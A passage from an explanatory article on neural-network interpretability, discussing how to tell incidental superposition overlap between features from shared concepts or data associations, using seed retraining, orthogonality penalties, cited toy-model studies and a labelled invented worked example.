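| Sharing a concept | Little damage from projection, but removing the common part damages both | More damage on questions that use the common part |

*Predicted results of projecting out one feature in each pair.*

In their steering experiments, Gong and colleagues used a partial version of this design by controlling for the similarity of descriptions. A language model still tended to rate the high-overlap pairs as more related than the matched low-overlap pairs, so a remaining difference in meaning could explain some of the apparent effect of overlap.

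Using several measures of relatedness would reduce this problem. A researcher could match pairs of features on their descriptions, people's ratings and how often the features occur in the same passage, then check whether a judge who doesn't know the overlaps can still tell the groups apart. If the judge does better than chance, the groups are still not well matched.

The features being compared must be matched for frequency, because frequency affects where training places a feature and how much losing part of its signal harms the model. The removals must also be equally strong. In the unlearning experiment that used random entities as a control, a stronger request could explain part of the extra damage. Comparing results at equal damage to the target would make this explanation less likely.

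### Training the model again

One test is to train another model from a different *seed*, the number that sets its random starting weights and the order or sampling of its data. The new model should learn the same useful concepts, but overlap that comes only from limited room need not involve the same pair again. If French and baseball overlap in one model but not in the next, a shared concept becomes less likely.

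*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, Anthropic, 2025) tested this idea on the connections between features. When two layers each store more features than they have dimensions, some features become connected simply because they share dimensions. These connections, called *interference weights*, generally don't help the model and may slightly increase its loss.

The researchers used the 2022 toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature active 2 per cent of the time. The table WᵀW then contains 10,000 connections. Since the task is to reproduce every feature, an ideal network with enough dimensions would need only 100 connections, one from each feature to itself. The researchers set individual connections to zero and used the change in loss to distinguish real connections from interference. In a later comparison, they counted a connection as real if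 removing it raised the loss by more than 0.0001.

They then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted its weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks. The interference weights were independent, so a false connection between two features in one network did not predict a false connection between the same features in the other.

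Olah and colleagues stopped training early because this made the results look more like those from an earlier study of a small language model. When they trained the networks fully, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

Networks that haven't been trained long enough can appear to superpose features even when they have enough dimensions for all of them. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports this in toy networks and traces it to short training. Comparisons between seeds should therefore use fully trained models where possible.

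In the simple network, real and interference weights are also easy to tell apart by size. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and useful connections between different features, the two kinds overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated them. The researchers could not find a setting in which this pattern survived full training. Some settings led both networks to the same arrangement, and others led them to two sharply different ones. The researchers describe the note as very preliminary and advise low confidence in all its claims.

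### Why some overlaps return

The toy result seems to conflict with the overlapping pairs that Gong and colleagues found in Pythia-70M and GPT-2 small. They also tested whether these overlaps could influence larger models. They put text that strongly activates latents overlapping with a target, such as place names, in front of a prompt and counted how often words of the target type entered the model's 30 most likely next words.

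With Llama 3.1 70B and place names as the target, this happened 28.2 per cent of the time with text from high-overlap latents, 23.1 per cent with text from low-overlap latents and 24.5 per cent with random text. But Gong and colleagues give figures for three kinds of target in five models, and high overlap did better than low overlap in 9 of the 15 cases. For numbers, it did better in only one of the five models.

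Olah and colleagues compared all the connections in two networks, whereas Gong and colleagues searched for pairs that occur in both models. Many pairs can recur even if most overlaps are specific to one model.

Associations in the training data could explain the recurring pairs. The features in the note's main experiments were independent, so nothing in the data favored placing any particular two together. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied these associations in a toy network with seven classes in two dimensions. They measured the overlap between every pair of classes and how well these overlaps agreed across seeds, where 1 means perfect agreement.

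| How the classes occur | 7 classes in 2 dimensions | 90 classes in 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| In pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| In a ring, each often with its neighbours | 0.88 | 0.80 |

*Average correlation between the overlaps in networks trained from different seeds, as Stevinson and colleagues report it.*

The stronger the pattern in the data, the more similar the overlaps were across separate networks, even though none of the classes shared a concept. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* gives a reason for networks to keep such overlaps, since correlated features can help reconstruct one another. An overlap that recurs across networks is therefore evidence against chance, but not necessarily evidence of a shared concept.

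To test whether French and baseball share a concept, researchers could adjust the training text so that the two appear together, and with the same other topics, no more often than chance would predict. They could then train several models on that text. If the overlap disappeared, association in the original text would be the likely cause. If the overlap appeared in every model, a shared concept would be more plausible.

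The positions of related features can also vary between seeds. When Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 alone, related classes such as cats and dogs tended to lie together in every run. When they started from a network trained on millions of other images, accuracy was near 100 per cent, and the order of the classes varied at random from run to run. They suggest that the clusters in the first experiment reflected which classes the networks confused. Cats and dogs are just as related in both experiments, so an overlap that disappears doesn't prove that two features are unrelated.

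Widening the model is a similar test. Incidental overlap is proportional to one over the square root of the width, so doubling the width should halve the expected loss from projection. The overlap of 0.5 between Paris and Lyon should stay the same as long as both directions still contain "French city". But overlaps due to association can also shrink, as they did for the months when the network had room to separate them, so changing the training text is a better way to distinguish association from incidental overlap.

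Dictionaries vary from run to run, so a researcher should estimate both directions from the same labelled texts in every model. Retraining also corrects for selection bias, since someone may have searched thousands of features in the first model to find a pair with a large overlap. The pair is fixed before the next model is tested, and two random directions at a width of 768 have only about a one in 30,000 chance of an overlap of 0.15 or more.

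### Keeping two features apart

Researchers can also prevent the overlap during training and see whether the joint damage disappears. One way is to add a penalty proportional to (wᵢ·wⱼ)² to the loss, where wᵢ and wⱼ are the current directions for French and baseball. The comparison model should start from the same weights and train on the same data, with an equal penalty on some other pair of features. Otherwise, a difference caused by random seeds could be mistaken for an effect of separating French from baseball.

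If the overlap was incidental, both abilities should remain as good as before, and removing French should no longer damage baseball. If the two abilities shared a concept, separating them might make learning harder, because the network would have to store the common part twice. Alternatively, the network could keep one copy and still satisfy the penalty, since two directions at right angles can have a common part, as in the second version of Paris and Lyon.

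Projecting out French would then leave baseball unharmed in either case, because the penalty has made the overlap zero. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher must repeat the broader removal that caused the original damage, such as unlearning French, and search again for a shared latent.

Stevinson and colleagues enforced this kind of separation in a toy network, but tested it with *adversarial attacks*, which are small changes to an input that make a network give the wrong answer. The network's inputs are divided into groups, one for each class, and the correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum. The network has to compress these inputs into fewer dimensions than there are classes.

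To move the answer from class j to class k most efficiently, an attacker should change each input i in proportion to

vᵢ·(vₖ − vⱼ)

where the v's are directions in the compressed layer. An input that belongs to a third class may therefore be useful to the attacker merely because its direction overlaps with the other two. The attacks that the researchers found by repeated small adjustments were very close to this formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97.

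When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. A second experiment used a crowded network but forced one class vector to stay at right angles to all the others during training. Attacks between the crowded classes, such as one from class 5 to class 3, left the inputs for class 1, the separated class, unchanged.

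This result follows from the formula, because a direction at right angles to both vⱼ and vₖ has a zero dot product with each. For the same reason, ablating one of the crowded classes by projecting out its direction would leave the readout of the separated class unchanged in that layer.

Stevinson and colleagues recorded which inputs the attacks changed, but did not ablate a class or measure the damage to another. Their classes had no concept in common, so the experiment shows how to remove incidental interference but not how a shared concept would respond. The result also applies to a single layer, whereas a language model could mix the two features again in later layers.

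Giving features separate directions doesn't protect a computation that needs several of them. The same paper describes a network trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division. The network represented its features at right angles, but attacks still succeeded by disturbing several of them at once. By analogy, ablating a feature for French could damage an answer that combines French and baseball, even if the two features' directions are at right angles.

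A later version of the paper reports that widening the compressed layer in ten-class image classifiers from two to ten dimensions raised ordinary accuracy from 57.6 to 89.1 per cent, but raised accuracy under attack only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. This is a further reason for caution, because giving one layer more room evidently didn't remove the other causes of vulnerability.

Separating one feature can also leave less room for the others. If seven features share two dimensions and one of them gets a dimension to itself, the remaining six must share the other. In a layer of 768 dimensions, separating one feature would have a negligible effect, but separating hundreds could just move the damage to other features.

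Methods that reduce overlap in general may change which features a network keeps. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, controlled superposition in toy networks by changing how often features are active, and also studied the effect of training on attacked inputs. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined why such training reduces superposition in the same kind of network, using 30 features with strong values and 70 with weak ones. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest sparsities.

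A similar change in a language model could make joint damage disappear because the model never learned baseball properly. Researchers should therefore check that the changed model is as good as the comparison model at both abilities before they remove any feature.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented, but the losses follow from the geometry. A developer projects the baseball feature out of a small language model, and the model gets worse at chess as well as baseball. Its arithmetic and cooking advice stay the same. The layer has 128 dimensions and about 5,000 features, so baseball's largest chance overlap with any other feature should be about 0.33. Baseball and chess overlap by 0.32, so chance alone could explain the damage.

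The developer first looks for a shared latent and finds one that fires on texts about competitive games. Removing only that latent's direction reduces the baseball signal by 25 per cent and the chess signal by 16 per cent. It also makes the model worse at identifying who won a match, in both baseball and chess. A second dictionary contains a similar latent, and removing random latents of the same strength has little effect.

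The measured damage is also close to the 10 per cent loss predicted by the squared overlap: chess loses 11 per cent of its signal when the developer removes baseball. It loses about 40 per cent of the part that represents competitive games, but only about 5 per cent of the rest.

The latent overlaps with baseball by 0.5 and with chess by 0.4, so it contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 to the overlap between baseball and chess. That leaves 0.12 for other causes, which the developer investigates with two controls. Bridge is as closely related to baseball as chess is and appears as often in the training text, but it overlaps with baseball less. Knitting is unrelated to baseball but overlaps with it as much as chess does.

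| Test | Bridge | Chess | Knitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss after removing only the game latent | 16% | 16% | 0 |
| Overlap with baseball | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Loss after removing baseball | 4% | 11% | 10% |
| Average overlap in three new seeds | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Loss after removing baseball, with the remaining overlap prevented in training | 4% | 4% | 0 |
| Verdict | Shared concept | Mixed | Incidental overlap |

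*Invented results. Losses are shares of each ability's own signal. The remaining overlap is the part that the game latent doesn't explain.*

In new seeds, chess and baseball still overlap by about 0.20, the amount that the game latent explains, but the remaining 0.12 disappears. The two rarely occur together in the training text, so an association between them is less likely. When the developer retrains the original model with a penalty on only the remaining overlap, chess loses 4 per cent of its signal when baseball is removed, the same as bridge. Both abilities are as good as before, so neither depended on that part of the overlap.

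The evidence that overlap caused the damage to chess is strong, because the size of the loss fits this explanation and preventing part of the overlap reduced the damage. The evidence for a shared concept is also good, since removing the game latent damages baseball, chess and bridge in the expected way. The evidence that the remaining overlap is incidental is only moderate, because it comes mainly from three new seeds and random overlaps in a layer this narrow typically vary by about 0.09.

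The shared concept accounts for 0.20 of the 0.32 overlap, or about five-eighths. The damage doesn't divide in the same proportion, because the loss is the square of the overlap. The shared part alone would cause a loss of 4 per cent and the incidental part alone 1.4 per cent, but together they cause a loss of 10 per cent. Nearly half of the damage therefore occurs only because the two parts add up.

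If the whole overlap had returned in every seed without a common latent, and the text had often mentioned baseball and chess together, association would have been the likely explanation. If the text had not often mentioned them together, the developer could not have determined the cause, because the dictionary might lack the relevant latent.

Given the mixed result, the developer can also make the removal more precise by subtracting the game component from the baseball direction and projecting out only the remainder. Chess then loses about 2 per cent of its signal instead of 10, but baseball keeps a quarter of its signal because the model still represents it as a competitive game.
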